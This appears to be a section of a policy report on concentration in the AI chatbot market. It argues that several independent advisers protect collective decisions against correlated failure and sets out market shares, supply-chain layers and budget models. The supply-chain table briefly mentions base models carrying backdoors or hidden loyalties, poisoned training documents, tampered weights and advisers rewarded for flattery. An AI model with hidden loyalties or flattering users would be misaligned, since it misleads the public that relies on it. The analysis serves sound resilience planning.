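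User data gives leading AI providers less of an advantage than people often assume. Users' questions and corrections give a provider more to train on, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement. They cite an argument that user data can even favour a lagging firm, if each extra batch improves a model less than the last. They and Naam, who doubts that AI is a natural monopoly, see little sign of strong network effects, since one ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when another joins.

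Defaults probably matter more. 林 (2026) points out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that Google puts Gemini into its search engine, Chrome, Android phones and office software, so people come across it without looking for it. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) predicts lock-in mostly in products like these, especially on phones, although regulators have paid more attention to chips and cloud computing.

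People also tend to stay with what they know. The share of new users of Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). More of them may have stayed simply because the product got better. cep's *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* also predicts that AI agents will make switching harder.

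### One market, three measurements

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot by every measure, but estimates of its lead differ widely. 林 reports its share of visits to chatbot websites, using data from the analytics company Similarweb. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives shares based on monthly users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app sessions for six chatbots. The last column shows the effective number of advisers that each set of shares implies if the advisers' errors are independent.

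| Source | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Newsday | Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | About 3.2 |
| 林 | Website visits, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 2.6 |
| EconoTimes | Web and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | | | About 1.5 |

Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as much in the first row as someone who asks ChatGPT twenty questions a day. Sessions are a better guide to how often people see a provider's verdicts, so the lowest figure is probably the most relevant. However, these counts can miss much of Google's reach. The billion users Google reports for the Gemini app don't include the more than a billion monthly users of "AI Mode" in its search engine.

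ChatGPT's lead has shrunk on two of the three measures. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from roughly 76% to around 53% within a year, though it has recovered slightly since. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026.

A large share of chatbot users is a much smaller share of voters. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that 28% of people in 37 countries visited one of the three leading chatbot websites in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. Even if all of them had relied on ChatGPT, they would have been fewer than the 38% of the public needed in the earlier example for one fault to mislead a majority. In Singapore the figure was 63%, so a single chatbot would have reached that threshold if three fifths of those visitors had relied on it. These estimates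 exclude people who use only the apps.

AI developers are much closer in model quality than in number of users. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Anthropic first, one from OpenAI second and one from Google third. The best open-weight models are some months behind. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in April 2026, compared with nine in January 2024. Eight developers had a model that was the best available at its price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months.

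Predictions about this market have dated quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite their description of the market. But they also noted that prices barely covered the cost of answering questions. In earlier digital markets, many firms made losses for years until only one or a few were left.

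Concentration doesn't prove that a provider is abusing its position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms can win a larger share of a market without competition weakening. But how a provider won its share hardly matters for correlated failure. An adviser with 80% of users exposes them all to its blind spots, whether it won them by being excellent or through a deal with a phone maker.

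### Chips, clouds, models and products

A town could choose among 50 advisers that run on four base models, in three cloud companies' data centres, on chips from one designer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides the industry into layers like these, and different faults arise at each. The cloud and chip shares below are the OECD's figures for 2023.

| Layer | How concentrated it is | Faults that arise there | What users would notice |
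|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors | Shortages, design flaws | Higher prices or slower answers from many brands |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% | Outages, stolen or altered model weights | Many brands stop at once, though altered weights may go unnoticed |
| Data and search indexes | Many developers collect the same web pages | Missing examples, poisoned documents, false pages | Possibly nothing, as several brands agree on a wrong verdict |
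| Base models | Eight developers lead on quality for price | Blind spots, backdoors, hidden loyalties | Possibly nothing, as every adviser built on the model errs |
| Advisers | Many products, but most people use one of three | Bad instructions, bad lists of sources, rewards for flattery | One brand behaves oddly |

The most concentrated layers mostly produce faults that people notice immediately. If a cloud company goes down, advisers stop answering, which is inconvenient but doesn't mislead anyone. Wrong verdicts shared by several brands usually start in the data or the base model. Nvidia's market share is therefore less of a concern for correlated failure than for competition regulation, though the price and supply of chips help determine who can afford to train a separate base model.

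Some companies operate at several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and controls Android. A company like that could introduce a bias at any of these layers, and outsiders would have fewer independent suppliers to ask about it. Rivals can also share an investor, or one can back another. Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia as a backer of both OpenAI and Mistral, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a backer of Anthropic.

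### Splitting one budget

How much accuracy a society loses by paying for several advisers depends on how quickly extra money reduces errors. Nobody has measured this, so the numbers in the following example are assumptions.

The table assumes that one adviser with the whole budget fails on 1% of questions, and that the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, so quadrupling the budget halves it. Five advisers that split the budget equally each fail √5 times as often, on about 2.2% of questions. The public divides equally among the advisers, and everyone follows their own adviser. In the last two columns, a fifth of each adviser's failures have a common cause that affects all the advisers at once.

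| Providers | Each one fails | Majority wrong, independent failures | Majority wrong, a fifth in common | At least one fails, a fifth in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.09% | 0.40% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.01% | 0.45% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 0.002% | 0.53% | 14% |

Five mediocre advisers protect a vote better than one excellent adviser. If their failures are independent, the risk is about a hundred times lower. If they have a fifth of their failures in common, the risk falls only by about half, and three advisers do slightly better than five. Three are enough to make coincidental failures rare, and dividing the budget further makes every adviser fail more often, which also makes shared failures more frequent.

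This protection means worse advice for the average reader, whose own adviser is wrong more than twice as often as a single shared provider would be. If the only harm is money lost to scams, one provider is clearly better. If five providers have a fifth of their failures in common, they are worth having only when a mistaken majority does at least 2.3 times as much harm as all the individual losses would if every reader were misled. A vote on a flood barrier could easily meet that condition and an irreversible choice in a long reflection almost certainly would, but a decision about which phone to buy would not.

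### What would reverse the preference

When coincidental failures are rare, the majority's failure rate is roughly each small adviser's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures in common. Five providers therefore protect a vote better than one if:

(small adviser's failure rate ÷ large adviser's failure rate) × share of failures in common < 1

In the example this is 2.24 × 0.2, or about 0.45, so five providers do better than one until about 45% of failures have a common cause. In this simple model, that share is almost the same as the correlation between two advisers' errors. The correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found for false claims would favour five providers, while the correlations of 0.59 for numerical estimates and 0.77 for forecasts would favour one. But the AI models tested erred far more often than the advisers in the example, and some of their shared errors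 may affect only two or three models at a time.

Money might also reduce failures more than the square root implies. If doubling a provider's budget halves its failures, each of the five fails 5% of the time, and their majority is wrong on 1.06% of questions, slightly more than the single provider's 1%. If money helps less, so that four times the budget removes only 29% of failures, each of the five fails 1.5% of the time, and their majority is wrong on only 0.3% of questions. Money seems likely to help less with blind spots caused by evidence nobody has collected, and more with testing and security, where a small provider may not be able to afford even the basic work.

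High fixed costs count against diversity because every provider has to pay them before it can improve anything. If each provider must first train its own base model, and the failure rate depends on the square root of the money left over, diversity stops being the better choice once one base model costs about 16% of the total budget. With five providers sharing the budget equally, that is four fifths of what each receives.

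One well-funded adviser is better than several different ones, however, when a single breach is enough to cause the harm. An attacker who needs to fool only one of five laboratories has a 9% chance of success if they use different advisers and a 1% chance if they all share the well-funded one. A government could reasonably pay for a variety of advisers for the public and a single excellent one for its pathogen laboratories.

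### What governments could do

The European Union could afford to train a base model with public money, but most small countries could not. The extrapolated cost of $3.8 billion is about $8 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, but about $640 a head in a country of six million. A public body could adapt an existing base model for much less, though the adapted model would have the same blind spots as the original. Few people might use a public adviser, and some would suspect it of favouring the government. It could still be worthwhile, because outside monitors could compare the commercial advisers with it.

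Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the market, and the OECD credits them with holding down prices. Their effect on correlated failure depends on what providers do with the savings. In the budget example, if a base model costs 16% of the total and five providers each train their own, each adviser fails 4.6% of the time and the majority fails 0.96% of the time. If they share the cost of one open-weight model, each adviser fails only 2.2% of the time. The majority then fails less often than with separate models, as long as sharing raises the proportion of failures common to all five from a fifth to no more than about 43%. Five companies that just put their own brand on the same model would probably exceed that. They would also all be exposed to an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy.

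Some ordinary competition policies could make advisers more alike. Korinek and Vipra suggest regulators might require companies to share training data and disclose their model designs. Either requirement would help new companies catch up, but a newcomer that trains on the leader's data may lack the same examples. For advisers, it would be better to help newcomers obtain data the leader lacks, such as local archives or records in smaller languages.

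Rules that make switching easier cost little. Korinek and Vipra note that a flat subscription fee discourages people from paying for a second provider, and that services offering several models for one fee would solve this. Such a service could automatically show a second opinion on important questions. But if everyone used the same service, its choice of models and instructions would become a new common cause of failure. Users already switch for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The American Bazaar reports that ChatGPT uninstalls surged after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Easier switching would therefore spread people among more providers but wouldn't necessarily lead them to better ones.

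Limits on defaults look more promising, because many people never change the adviser their device came with. Regulators could require phone makers to let new owners choose from a list, or to assign one at random from those that meet a minimum standard. Random assignment among five equally popular advisers would raise the effective number of advisers, measured by market share, to five, at almost no public expense. It would also give some people a worse adviser than they have now, so the standard would have to be high. Regulators would also need to act quickly. Matthias Kullas of cep warns that antitrust proceedings are "too slow for exponential technologies", and Korinek and Vipra think regulators should have stronger powers to act before a takeover than after it.

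Shared testing would reduce the main disadvantage of being a small provider. The 50 hacking tests that would cost EquiStamp at least $2.5 million would cost at least $100,000 per provider if 25 providers split the bill. If all 25 use the same tests, however, they might improve only at what those tests measure and overlook the same things. The testing body could reduce this risk by keeping part of the set secret, replacing it often, and giving each provider a different sample. Shared testing is probably the best value of these policies because it lowers the fixed cost in the budget example without making the models themselves more alike.

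A government deal that gives a whole population one chatbot has the opposite effect. It could benefit people who can't afford a subscription, and a single large contract should get a good price. But if 60% of the public take up the offer and half of them follow the chatbot's verdicts, 30% of the public will be wrong whenever the chatbot is. In the earlier example, 29% was enough to make the majority wrong on a question that 70% of people would have got right on their own.

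The government could instead divide the contract among three providers and assign people to them at random. It would lose some of the discount and have to support three products. In return, a fault in one product would reach at most about 10% of the public through people who follow their adviser, unless the other products had the same fault. Officials could also compare the three groups' beliefs to detect a slight bias.

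### The missing accounts

Whether a society can afford five good advisers depends mostly on figures that providers keep private. Regulators would need to know what each provider spends on training, adapting, testing, securing and running its adviser, with the adviser's share of training costs separated from that of the base model's other uses. They would also need to know how many mistakes each additional million dollars prevented. Companies could report these figures confidentially, since rivals would learn a good deal from them.

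A public competition could measure the trade-off. One team would get $50 million to build an adviser, and five others would get $10 million each. None of the small teams could use another's base model, and an independent body would test all six advisers on the same 10,000 unpublished articles. Under the assumptions of the budget example, the large team's adviser would misjudge about 100 articles, while most of the small teams' advisers would misjudge the same article in only about 45 cases, a difference too large to be explained by chance. At an assumed $500 per article, the test would cost another $5 million.

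In a second round, the small teams could share one open-weight model and spend the savings on testing. If their majority vote made fewer mistakes than before, a society could save money by encouraging many products on a common base instead of paying for separate base models. If the large team won both rounds, the money would be better spent on one adviser, backed by other kinds of checks.
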